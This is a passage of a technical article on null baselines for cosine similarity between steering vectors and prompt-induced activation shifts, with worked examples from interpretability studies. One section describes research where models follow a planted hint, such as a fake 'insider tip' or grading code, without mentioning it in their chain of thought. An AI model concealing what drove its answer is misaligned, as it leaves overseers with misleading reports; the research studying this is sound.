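# Null baselines and reliability ceilings for cosine similarity between activation difference vectors

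## Difference vectors and the cosine between them

Cosine similarity between activation difference vectors measures whether two influences on a language model change its internal state in the same direction. The two influences are often a prompt and a steering vector. A prompt is an instruction in the text, such as "be honest". A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the model's internal state while it generates text, to push its behaviour one way. Both can target the same behaviour, which raises the question of whether they produce it through the same internal change. The usual method computes the average change in internal state under each influence and reports the cosine of the angle between the two averages. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and -1 if they point in opposite directions. Real results tend to fall somewhere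 in between and are hard to interpret without something to compare them with.

### The residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. It first looks up a vector, meaning a list of numbers, for every token. These vectors then go through a stack of layers, each of which has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "blue" can come to reflect the question around it. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the vector that was already there, an update that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

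$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is just the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have added. The activation at a given layer and token position is the value of the residual stream there.

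Llama 2-7B-Chat has 32 layers, so a text of 50 tokens produces 1,600 activation vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, and a researcher has to choose which to use. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) mostly used layer 13, at the position of the answer token (such as "Yes" or "No") that ends each text. The position matters because, as Braun points out, producing an answer token takes different computations from producing the token after it.

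### Subtracting one average from another

A single activation mixes the topic, the grammar, the place in the text and much else. To isolate one contrast, researchers collect texts under two conditions, average the activations within each, and subtract. The result is a mean-difference vector. For two sets of texts that need not match in size, *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) gives the formula, here with $n_+$ texts in one set and $n_-$ in the other:

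$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i} h(x_i^+) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{j} h(x_j^-)$$

Often the texts come in pairs that differ only in the thing of interest. The formula in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) then averages the differences within the $n$ pairs, at a fixed layer and token position:

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \left( h(x_i^+) - h(x_i^-) \right)$$

Averaging the differences between paired texts gives the same vector as subtracting the two averages over the same texts. Pairing still helps when both texts in a pair contain the same question, because the effects specific to that question cancel and the average stabilizes with fewer examples.

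An invented case shows the recipe at work. Take a model whose residual stream has only three numbers, and two questions: "Is the sky often blue?" and "Is ice hotter than steam?" The model reads each question with a true answer, then with a false answer, then with the true answer again but with "Be honest." at the front. Suppose these are the activations at the answer token:

| What the model reads | Sky question | Ice question | Average |
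|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | (31, 8, 7) | (33, 5, 2) | (32, 6.5, 4.5) |
| False answer | (29, 7, 3) | (31, 4, 6) | (30, 5.5, 4.5) |
| "Be honest." plus true answer | (32, 9, 9) | (34, 4, 4) | (33, 6.5, 6.5) |

Subtracting the activation for false answers from the activation for true answers gives (2, 1, 0). Researchers can use this difference as a steering vector by adding it to the residual stream during generation. For true answers, subtracting the activation without "Be honest." in the prompt from the activation with it gives the prompt-induced shift, (1, 0, 2).

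Real studies do the same thing with more texts and more numbers. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes how Activation Addition, which subtracts one prompt's activations from another's, developed into Contrastive Activation Addition, which averages over many pairs. Both methods steer by replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$ at a chosen layer, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) measures a prompt-induced shift as the average change in the residual stream when a system prompt (a standing instruction ahead of the conversation) describes a trait instead of being neutral. The two kinds of vector can overlap, since Braun built some steering vectors by contrasting an instruction that encourages a behaviour with one that discourages it.

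### What the subtraction removes and what it keeps

Subtraction removes whatever the two conditions have in common on average. All the invented activations start with a number around 30, which has nothing to do with honesty, and subtraction removes it from both difference vectors. Real activations have a large common part too. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, using UniAR, a model that generates both text and images. At the middle layers, two random activations from the same medium had a cosine of about 0.75, and a text activation and an image activation had a cosine of 0.65. Nearly all raw activations would therefore look similar when compared. A constant offset cancels in a difference vector, so it cannot inflate the cosine between two difference vectors.

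A difference vector includes everything that differs on average between the two conditions, even differences that were not intended. On the sky question alone, true minus false is (2, 1, 4), because the true answer is "Yes" and the third number tracks that word. On the ice question alone it is (2, 1, -4), because the true answer is "No". The word drops out of the average only because the data set has as many true "No"s as true "Yes"es. Prompts can also add unintended differences. "Be honest." makes the text longer and adds an instruction, and either change may move the activations regardless of what the instruction asks for. Using a neutral prompt in the comparison run removes some of these effects. Zeng and colleagues took similar care with pictures by editing one image towards happy and towards sad, and instructing the editing model to keep the subject, pose, framing and background. Even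 with careful pairs, many difference vectors can share a component, regardless of the concept each was meant to capture.

### Cosine similarity

The cosine similarity of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

For the steering vector (2, 1, 0) and the prompt-induced shift (1, 0, 2), the inner product is 2×1 + 1×0 + 0×2 = 2. The lengths are √(4 + 1 + 0) = √5 and √(1 + 0 + 4) = √5. The cosine is therefore 2/(√5 × √5) = 0.4, which corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees.

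If we keep the same prompt-induced shift but build the steering vector from only one question, the cosine rises to 0.98 with the sky question and falls to -0.59 with the ice question. The imaginary model handles honesty the same way in all three calculations; only the balance of "Yes" and "No" changes.

The cosine discards much of the information in two difference vectors, but it suits the residual stream because it does not depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues explain that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. Such a rotation does not change the cosine either.

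The cosine ignores length. The vectors (2, 1, 0) and (200, 100, 0) have the same cosine with any third vector, although adding the longer one to the activations would affect the model far more. The difference vector from a prompt that barely changes the activations can therefore have a cosine of 0.9 with a steering vector large enough to overwhelm them.

Cosine similarity can also be computed between any two vectors of equal length, regardless of where they came from, so a vector from layer 12 can be compared with one from layer 41. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares vectors across layers on the grounds that the additive residual stream gives all layers one shared space. A shared space makes the comparison possible, but it does not guarantee that later layers use a direction in the same way as earlier ones.

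The cosine's most awkward omission is the vectors' effect on behaviour. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) examines steering methods that imitate the activations a prompt produces. Methods that steer at every layer learned vectors with low cosines to each other, even at layers where each method's activations stayed close to the prompted ones. This is probably because what one layer adds persists through later layers, so different methods can divide the same total change among the layers differently. Zeng and colleagues found that in Emu3.5, another model that generates text and images, text-derived and image-derived vectors had cosines close to zero for every concept except colour. Yet the text-derived vectors steered image generation slightly better on average, with a ratio of 1.10. The image-derived vectors were weak in that model, which raises the ratio, but steering clearly did not require a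 high cosine. Across their three models, the rank correlation between cosine and transfer success was a moderate 0.38.

### The true difference and its estimate

Two questions make a tiny sample, and another two would have given somewhat different vectors. It helps to write the vector that a researcher computes, $\hat v$, as the vector the researcher is after plus an error:

$$\hat v = v + e$$

Here $v$ is the true difference, the vector that the same recipe would yield with unlimited texts of the same kind. The sampling error $e$ comes from having only some of those texts, and it averages to zero over repeated samples. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, works out the simplest case for harmful requests minus harmless ones. If activations within each class have variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate and each class has $n$ examples, the error has variance $2\sigma^2/n$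 in every coordinate.

That looks harmless until one counts the coordinates. With $\sigma = 1$ and 100 examples per class, the typical error in one coordinate is only 0.14. Over 4,096 coordinates it adds up to an error vector about 9 units long. If the true difference is also 9 units long, the estimate contains as much noise as signal. (Real activations scatter more in some directions than in others, so this is a sketch of the problem and no substitute for measuring it.)

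"True" here is relative to the recipe, which may not capture honesty. More data shrinks $e$ but doesn't remove a confound from $v$. For example, if a researcher used only questions whose correct answer is "Yes", the estimate would approach (2, 1, 4) as the data grew, and that vector includes the effect of the word "Yes".

The errors in two vectors can also be dependent. In the invented example, the unprompted runs with true answers are added in the steering vector and subtracted in the prompt-induced shift, so chance variation in those runs pushes the two vectors in opposite directions. Independent errors usually bring the cosine closer to zero. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) notes that even two estimates of the same direction will generally have a cosine below 1.

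### Is 0.4 high or low?

Published results conflict on whether a cosine of 0.4 is large. Zeng and colleagues compared a happy–sad vector from text with one from images and found a cosine of 0.47 at UniAR's middle layers, while cosines for random directions stayed within 0.03 of zero. Against that baseline, 0.4 is very large.

A cosine of 0.4 looks poor beside the results of *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), a study of emotion directions in a speech model. The study split its ten speakers into two halves and computed every direction separately in each half. The "angry" direction from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with "angry" from the other and 0.60 with "surprise", so 0.4 would be lower than the cosine between two different emotions.

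Estimates of Varshney's direction between harmful and harmless requests in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, had a cosine of about 0.98 to 0.99 when computed from separate halves of the data, depending on the layer. If two versions of that direction computed from similar amounts of data had a cosine of 0.4, sampling error alone would not explain it.

Interpreting a cosine between two difference vectors requires at least three other cosines for comparison. The first is the cosine expected by chance between directions with no real connection. In a space of thousands of dimensions, these cosines are close to zero if the directions favour no part of the space, but they may spread further if the directions resemble real activations. The second is the cosine between vectors for unrelated concepts, such as the shift produced by "Be honest." and a steering vector for politeness or for writing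 in French. The third is the cosine between two estimates of the same direction from separate data.

Suppose steering vectors for unrelated concepts reach a cosine of 0.35 and repeated estimates of the same direction reach 0.9. Then a cosine of 0.4 between the honesty prompt and the honesty vector is weak evidence of a link to honesty. If unrelated concepts reach only 0.05 and repeated estimates only 0.45, the same 0.4 is nearly as high as the data allow.

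## Cosines judged against random directions in two steering studies

The easiest way to judge a cosine is to compare it with the cosine between two random directions, which requires no extra data. In a high-dimensional space that cosine is close to zero, and how close depends only on the number of dimensions. Two steering studies from 2026 use this isotropic baseline, and both report enough about behaviour to show how much a cosine above it means.

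### The cosine between two random directions

A random direction here is equally likely to point anywhere. Dividing a vector of $d$ independent standard normal draws by its length gives a random direction in $d$ dimensions.

Let $u$ and $v$ be two such vectors, each of length 1, so that their cosine is simply the inner product $u \cdot v$. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of posts that AI agents write to each other, works out the typical size of this cosine in a few steps. Rotating both vectors together changes no angle, so we can turn the space until $u$ lies along the first axis, $u = (1, 0, \ldots, 0)$. The inner product then picks out a single coordinate of $v$:

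$$\cos(u, v) = u \cdot v = v_1$$

The squares of all the coordinates of $v$ add up to 1. No axis differs from any other, so each square has the same expected value, $1/d$. Each coordinate is also as likely to be positive as negative, so its mean is 0. That gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(u,v)] = 0, \qquad \text{SD}[\cos(u,v)] = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[v_1^2]} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Only $v$ has to be random for this to work. The other vector can be any direction fixed in advance, such as a real steering vector.

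With $d$ = 4,096 the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.05 is therefore 0.05 × 64 = 3.2 standard deviations from zero. Turning that into a probability requires the whole distribution, which *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives in an appendix. The density at a cosine of $z$ is proportional to

$$(1 - z^2)^{(d-3)/2}$$

*ABID* (2020), a paper on estimating the dimension of data, proves the equivalent result that $(1 + \cos\theta)/2$ follows a beta distribution with both parameters equal to $(d-1)/2$. For large $d$, the cosine is almost exactly normally distributed with variance $1/d$. In 4,096 dimensions, about 0.14% of random pairs have a cosine further from zero than 0.05.

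The same cosine means very different things in small and large spaces:

| Dimensions | Standard deviation of a random cosine | Standard deviations in a cosine of 0.05 | Random pairs further from zero than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.1 | 95% |
| 384 | 0.051 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 768 | 0.036 | 1.4 | 17% |
| 2,560 | 0.020 | 2.5 | 1.1% |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 3.2 | 0.14% |

In three dimensions the exponent in the density is zero, so every cosine from -1 to 1 is equally likely. The invented honesty prompt and honesty vector were in a three-number residual stream and had a cosine of 0.4. In that space, 60% of random pairs have a cosine at least that far from zero. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.4 is almost 26 standard deviations from zero.

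In high dimensions, a cosine can easily exceed the random baseline by three standard deviations even when the two vectors are nearly orthogonal. At a cosine of 0.05, for example, only 0.25% (0.05²) of one vector's squared length lies along the other.

### Steering models to mention a hint

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can leave out things that affected the answer. For example, if a question comes with a hint that favours one option, a model may follow the hint without mentioning it. In *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (2026), Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots used steering vectors to make such reasoning more faithful. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (July 2026), Nguyen, Cox and colleagues tested whether that kind of steering carries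 over to new hints and questions.

The researchers tested Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B on multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and BBH (difficult reasoning tasks). Each question carried a cue pointing to a wrong option. The cue was a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the option, a block of metadata that listed it as the answer, grading code that accepted it, or an "insider tip" telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system and that the option was correct. The researchers tried all four cues on GPQA and used the Stanford cue on all three question sets.

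For every combination of model, question set and cue, the researchers used about two thirds of the questions to build the steering vector and the rest to test it. A judge model decided whether each chain of thought mentioned the cue. The main type of vector was the average activation over responses that mentioned the cue, minus the average over responses that did not. On GPQA, between 41 and 201 responses mentioned the cue and between 76 and 242 did not. To steer, the researchers scaled the vector to length 1, multiplied it by 5 and added it at one layer to every token the model generated. They then measured the change in the share of responses that mentioned the cue.

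The residual streams of these models have 2,560 to 4,096 dimensions, so cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020. According to the appendix, any cosine beyond 0.05 exceeds three standard deviations. This is true for 4,096 dimensions, but 0.05 is only 2.5 standard deviations for 2,560. The error hardly matters because most of the cosines the study discusses are far larger.

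Here are the results for vectors built with the Stanford cue on different question sets:

| Model | BBH and GPQA | BBH and MMLU | GPQA and MMLU | Change in share of responses mentioning the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.03 | near zero on all three sets |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.42 | near zero on BBH and MMLU, +0.05 on GPQA |
| Gemma-3 12B | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.78 | +0.10 on BBH, +0.06 on GPQA, +0.26 on MMLU |

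Gemma-3 12B had the most encouraging results. Its GPQA and MMLU vectors had a cosine of 0.78, and three of its four cue vectors on GPQA were also similar to one another: 0.82 for the professor and the insider tip, 0.65 for the professor and the metadata, and 0.49 for the metadata and the tip. Even 0.49 is 30 standard deviations above zero. Only the grading-code vector did not align with the others. Gemma-3 12B was also the only model that steering reliably affected, so the high cosines could mean that the vectors share a direction for mentioning hints.

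In Qwen-3.5 9B, the cosines were far above those expected from random directions, but steering had almost no effect. The cosines ranged from 0.30 to 0.64, or 19 to 41 standard deviations above zero, including those for a fourth vector that the researchers built from all three question sets together. On GPQA with the Stanford cue, steering caused 15% of responses to gain a mention of the cue and 10% to lose one. Across all four GPQA cues, the share of responses that mentioned the cue rose from 47% to 48%. Nguyen and colleagues describe the effect as null and conclude that moderate alignment does not by itself predict successful steering. Some of the alignment may come from shared data, since the fourth vector uses the same question sets as the other three. Without that vector, the cosines range from 0.33 to 0.46, which is still far above what random directions would give.

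In Gemma-3 4B, the vectors for the grading code and the insider tip had a cosine of -0.84, which the researchers note but do not interpret. They also built synthetic vectors from template responses that either acknowledged or ignored the cue, instead of the model's own responses, and took all of these vectors from one middle layer. The synthetic vectors for the same model and cues had a cosine of 0.91. Both values are more than 40 standard deviations from zero, but the first would imply that the two cues have opposite directions and the second that they have nearly the same one. Steering this model also barely changed its behaviour.

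The researchers chose the layer for each main vector separately, using the one where a simple classifier best predicted whether the response would mention the cue. As they acknowledge, this criterion was weak because every classifier fitted its training data perfectly. The BBH vector for Gemma-3 12B came from layer 3, while the GPQA and MMLU vectors came from layers 15 and 10. In general, the vectors that failed to align came from layers 1 to 7, so a low cosine might reflect layer depth and have little to do with the cue or the questions.

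Vectors with low cosines could also have similar effects. The BBH vector in Gemma-3 12B had a cosine of only 0.04 with the MMLU vector, but it still made the model mention the cue more often on MMLU. On GPQA with the Stanford cue, vectors optimized by gradient descent to make chosen responses more likely had cosines within 0.04 of zero with the vectors from averaging in all three models, yet their effects on behaviour were comparable. On MMLU, where steering worked best, all four construction methods raised the share of responses mentioning the cue by 0.24 to 0.28 in Gemma-3 12B.

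The BBH vector's cosine of 0.15 with the GPQA vector is nine standard deviations above zero, yet the study describes the BBH vector as aligned with none of the others. The study therefore does not use its own baseline as the threshold for alignment. Its reading is sensible, but it depends on a judgment about what counts as a large cosine, which cannot come from random directions.

### The same concept from text and from images

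Zeng and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in their October 2026 study, because both vectors came from the same layer and the two sets of examples had very little in common on the surface. For each of eight concepts, they made 100 pairs of short sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", and recorded the activation at the last word. They also made 100 pairs of images, each by editing one picture in opposite directions, and averaged the activations over all the image tokens. Both steering vectors were mean-difference vectors.

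Their three models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, have random-direction standard deviations of 0.016, 0.014 and 0.018. Dividing a cosine by that number gives its z-score. At the middle layers, the text and image vectors for each concept compared as follows, with z-scores in brackets:

| Concept | UniAR | Emu3.5 | Liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (blue or red) | 0.60 (39) | 0.19 (14) | 0.36 (20) |
| Emotion (sad or happy) | 0.47 (30) | 0.09 (6) | 0.02 (1) |
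| Age (young or old) | 0.31 (20) | 0.07 (5) | 0.05 (3) |
| Cleanness (clean or dirty) | 0.20 (13) | 0.01 (1) | 0.08 (5) |
| Chaos (peaceful or chaotic) | 0.14 (9) | 0.00 (0) | 0.07 (4) |
| Depth (far or near) | 0.03 (2) | -0.01 (-1) | 0.08 (4) |
| Size (small or large) | -0.02 (-1) | -0.02 (-1) | -0.01 (-1) |
| Position (left or right) | -0.02 (-2) | 0.01 (1) | 0.03 (2) |

The researchers count a cosine as above the random baseline if it exceeds two standard deviations. Excluding position, which had little steering effect, 30 of the 42 cosines from UniAR and Liquid across early, middle and late layers passed this test. Chance would produce about one, so this is strong evidence that the vectors are more aligned than random directions. But a high z-score can make weak alignment look strong. Depth in Liquid has a z-score of 4 but a cosine of only 0.08, which means that projecting one vector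 onto the other captures about 0.6% of its squared length.

Sampling noise explains little of the spread. When Zeng and colleagues computed each vector twice from random halves of its pairs, the two versions had a cosine of at least 0.91, except for the image vectors for emotion and position in Emu3.5 and Liquid, which ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. UniAR's text and image vectors for size are both stable, so they do point in unrelated directions. Noise may have lowered the emotion cosines in Emu3.5 and Liquid somewhat, but according to the theory of split-half agreement, vectors with a split-half cosine of at least 0.45 could still have text-image cosines far above the 0.09 and 0.02 that the researchers found.

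The isotropic baseline can be very misleading for raw activations. UniAR's cosine of 0.65 between a random text activation and a random image activation has a z-score above 40 against random directions, even though the two activations were chosen without regard to their content. To remove the common offset, Zeng and colleagues scaled every activation to length 1 and subtracted the midpoint between the text average and the image average. The cosine then dropped from 0.75 to 0.17 between two random text activations, from 0.74 to 0.16 between two random image activations, and from 0.65 to -0.17 between one of each. Positive cosines within each type and a negative cosine of similar size between types are what one would expect if text lies on one side of the midpoint and images on the other.

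Steering vectors do not contain this offset. The happy–sad cosine of 0.47 shows that the step from sad to happy points in a partly similar direction for images and sentences, not that happy images lie close to happy sentences. The two media occupy separate regions, and in UniAR the average happy image was 53 times further from the average happy sentence than from the average sad image.

Whether a shared direction matters for behaviour is a separate matter, and here the evidence is mixed. To measure transfer, the researchers had a judge model compare steered and unsteered outputs over a range of strengths. They divided the score of the vector from the other medium by the score of the vector from the same medium, so a ratio of 1 means that the borrowed vector works just as well. Behind the overall rank correlation of 0.38 between cosine and transfer lie six quite different results:

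| Model | Text vectors steering images | Image vectors steering text |
|---|---|---|
| UniAR | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| Emu3.5 | -0.27 | 0.47 |
| Liquid | -0.12 | 0.69 |

Zeng and colleagues point out that in each model the correlation is higher in the direction where the same-medium vector steers well, which makes the ratio more reliable. This explanation is plausible, but another of their checks weakens the case. When they correlated the cosine with the borrowed vector's own score, without dividing, the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.35 for Liquid and from 0.47 to 0.04 for Emu3.5. Only UniAR's correlation for text vectors steering images stayed high, at 0.80. Each correlation also uses only 21 points, from seven concepts at three depths, and the three depths of one concept are hardly independent.

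The gap is clearer for single concepts. At UniAR's middle layers, the depth vectors had a cosine of 0.03, yet each worked almost as well in the other medium as the native vector did, with ratios of 0.85 for images and 0.96 for text. The colour vectors had the highest cosine in the comparison, 0.60. The text colour vector steered images as well as the native vector did (1.00), but the image colour vector had less than half the native effect on text (0.47).

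### What random directions rule out

A cosine far outside the isotropic baseline rules out only the hypothesis that at least one of the two vectors is a random direction, equally likely to point anywhere and unrelated to the other. Qwen-3.5 9B's cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 do rule it out, but hardly anyone would have believed it anyway. Both vectors come from the same model, usually from the same averaging recipe, and often from overlapping questions. Any of these can raise the cosine even if the vectors share no concept.

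*SteerCheck* (2026), a study of how to audit steering vectors, describes isotropic directions as a null that "preserves nothing but scale". Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If difference vectors varied evenly within only 100 dimensions, chance cosines would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and a cosine of 0.2 would drop from 13 standard deviations to two. This is the reason to also draw random directions with realistic covariance. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* gives a similar warning about its own threshold of three standard deviations, since the vectors it studies are not isotropic and may share components.

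The study of hints has a further problem that comparison with random directions cannot detect. Each model gave one response per question, so the responses that mentioned a cue came from different questions than the responses that did not. The difference vector therefore also reflects other differences between those questions, such as length, topic or difficulty. On GPQA, the four cues were attached to largely the same questions. If a model tends to comment on hints when a question is long, for example, the vectors for different cues will all partly reflect question length, and their cosines will rise even if mentioning a professor and mentioning metadata have nothing else in common. The study does not show that this happened, but a z-score of 30 does not rule it out.

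Zeng and colleagues have a stronger case because their pairs hold the subject fixed and a sentence shares few accidental features with an edited photograph, not because of their z-scores. Their weak results also support it. If a component common to all text and image vectors had produced UniAR's cosine of 0.47 for emotion, it should also have raised the cosine for size, which is -0.02 even though the text and image vectors for size are both stable. A more direct check would compare the text vector for emotion with the image vectors for age, cleanness and colour, to see whether its cosine with the image vector for emotion is clearly higher.

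## Concept directions tested against shuffled and covariance-matched data

The isotropic baseline does not account for anisotropy, the tendency of real activations to vary far more along some directions than others. Two unrelated vectors that both lie mostly along the same few high-variance directions will often have a large cosine, positive or negative. The covariance-matched baseline accounts for this by using random vectors with the same covariance as real activations or differences.

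### The effective number of dimensions

Let $x$ and $y$ be independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance $C$, the matrix that records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. If we hold $x$ fixed and average over $y$, the squared inner product has the expected value $x^\top C x$. Averaging over $x$ as well gives

$$\mathbb{E}[(x \cdot y)^2] = \operatorname{tr}(C^2)$$

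where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Each vector has an expected squared length of $\operatorname{tr}(C)$. As long as the lengths stay fairly close to their average, we can divide one by the other:

$$\text{SD}[\cos(x,y)] \approx \frac{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(C^2)}}{\operatorname{tr}(C)} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

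The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $C$, which are the variances of the data along its principal axes. $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective number of dimensions, also called the participation ratio. If all the variances are equal, $d_{\text{eff}} = d$ and the formula reduces to the isotropic $1/\sqrt{d}$.

Suppose a residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, with a variance of 900 along 20 of its axes and 1 along the other 4,076. The variances add up to 22,076 and their squares to 16,204,076, so the standard deviation of a chance cosine is √16,204,076 / 22,076, or about 0.18. This is the same as in a space with about 30 dimensions of equal variance. If all 4,096 dimensions had equal variance, the standard deviation would be 0.016. A cosine of 0.4 is 2.2 standard deviations from zero in the uneven case and almost 26 in the even one. If activations in Qwen-3.5 9B were this uneven, the cosines of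 0.30 to 0.64 that Nguyen and colleagues found would be 1.6 to 3.5 standard deviations from zero.

This baseline is equally wide whether each group has 50 texts or 5,000. If two groups of texts do not truly differ, their mean-difference vector is pure sampling error, with a covariance proportional to $C$. A larger sample shrinks the vector, but cosine similarity does not depend on length, so the spread of cosines between such vectors from independent samples stays the same.

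The formula gives only the spread of the cosines. When one direction dominates, extreme cosines are more common than under a normal distribution with that spread. It is safer to draw many random vectors with covariance $C$ and compute the percentiles from their cosines.

### Baselines in real models

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, did this while studying how models represent moral content and decide to refuse requests. At the token positions that hold the content of a request, the results varied enormously between models:

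| Model | Effective dimensions | Standard deviation from the formula | 95th percentile of covariance-matched cosines | Effective dimensions after standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 43 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.995 | 39 |

In Qwen, nearly all the variance lies along one direction, and a single coordinate holds 59% of it. Random vectors with this covariance nearly all lie along the same line, so even a cosine of 0.99 would not be unusual. Qwen's real difference vectors for "ethics" and "moral" had a cosine of 0.90 (ignoring the sign), but this mostly reflects the coordinates with the most variance and is not strong evidence of a shared concept.

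Reblitz-Richardson's main remedy is standardisation, which divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before computing the vectors and the baseline. This restores a usable number of dimensions, but it can also shrink real signals in high-variance coordinates. In one test, a refusal direction overlapped with a set of moral directions more than the control directions did after standardisation (0.20 against 0.10). When Reblitz-Richardson instead removed the high-variance coordinates, the refusal direction overlapped less than the controls did (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). Both corrections are reasonable but they give opposite results, so neither settles whether the refusal direction overlaps with the moral directions more than the controls do.

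The effective number of dimensions also depends on token position. At the end of the prompt, it was only 14.7 in OLMo, 10.2 in Llama and 8.6 in Qwen. Qwen's directions for refusing a request and for judging it morally had a cosine similarity of 0.32 there. That is 19 standard deviations above zero under the isotropic baseline for Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, but below the covariance-matched baseline's 95th percentile of 0.42.

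A cosine close to zero also needs a baseline. The refusal and judgment directions had cosines of no more than about 0.10 in OLMo and 0.08 in Llama, which Reblitz-Richardson interprets as active separation between refusal and judgment. But by the formula, roughly 30% of random pairs in OLMo and 20% in Llama would have cosines at least that close to zero. The data show no link between refusal and judgment, but they are not good evidence of active separation.

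### Whitening and the choice of inner product

Standardisation changes the cosine as well as the baseline, which raises the question of which cosine is the right one. Unlike a rotation, stretching the residual stream along some axes changes the cosines. The model's output offers no guide here. In its last step, a model compares the final activation $\lambda(x)$ with a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token in its vocabulary, known as that token's unembedding vector. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, we can multiply all the unembedding vectors by any invertible matrix $A$ and undo this by multiplying the activations by $A^{-\top}$:

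$$(A^{-\top}\lambda(x))^\top (A\,\gamma(y)) = \lambda(x)^\top \gamma(y)$$

Every prediction stays the same, while the cosines between unembedding vectors, or between activations, can change completely.

Whitening is one such stretch. It rescales the space so that the data have a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlations. For unembedding vectors with covariance $\Sigma$, it replaces $\gamma(y)$ with

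$$g(y) = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma])$$

An ordinary inner product between whitened difference vectors equals $u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v$ in the original space, so their cosine becomes

$$\cos_\Sigma(u,v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma^{-1} u}\;\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}}$$

The vectors (10, 1) and (10, -1) have an ordinary cosine of 0.98. If the two dimensions have variances of 100 and 1, whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and turns the vectors into (1, 1) and (1, -1), which are at right angles. Whitening can also reverse the sign of the cosine. For (10, 3) and (-10, 3), the cosine changes from -0.83 to 0.80.

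Kiho Park and colleagues proposed this as a causal inner product. They wanted concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, to be orthogonal (at right angles). They showed that under this inner product a concept has the same representation among the unembedding vectors as among the final activations. However, whitening also gives the token vectors as many effective dimensions as nominal ones, so unrelated tokens have cosines near zero by default. A study that reports near-zero cosines after whitening as a discovery has to show that they are not just this default.

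### Do "animal" and "mammal" meet at right angles?

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, reported such a discovery. They built a vector for each concept from the whitened unembedding vectors of the words that belong to it. If $p$ is the vector for a parent concept such as "animal" and $c$ the vector for a child such as "mammal", their claim is that

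$$p \cdot (c - p) = 0$$

The difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is orthogonal to the vector for "animal". The test used the language model Gemma and 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that organizes words into categories and subcategories.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, ran the original code on emotion words, grouped under headings such as joy and sadness, and on five nonsense categories of about a hundred unrelated words each. The plots showed much the same right angles as those for animals. An untrained model's random unembedding vectors also produced these angles, even though such a model cannot encode that a dog is an animal.

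To explain this, Golechha and colleagues start with a vocabulary of six letters in a space with at least as many dimensions. Whitening can then make all six token vectors exactly orthogonal. Suppose somebody declares that a, b and c form a category and that a alone forms a subcategory. With vectors of length 1, the parent is $p = (a+b+c)/3$ and the child is $c = a$ (here the child's vector, not the letter c). Then

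$$p \cdot c = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad p \cdot p = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad p \cdot (c - p) = 0$$

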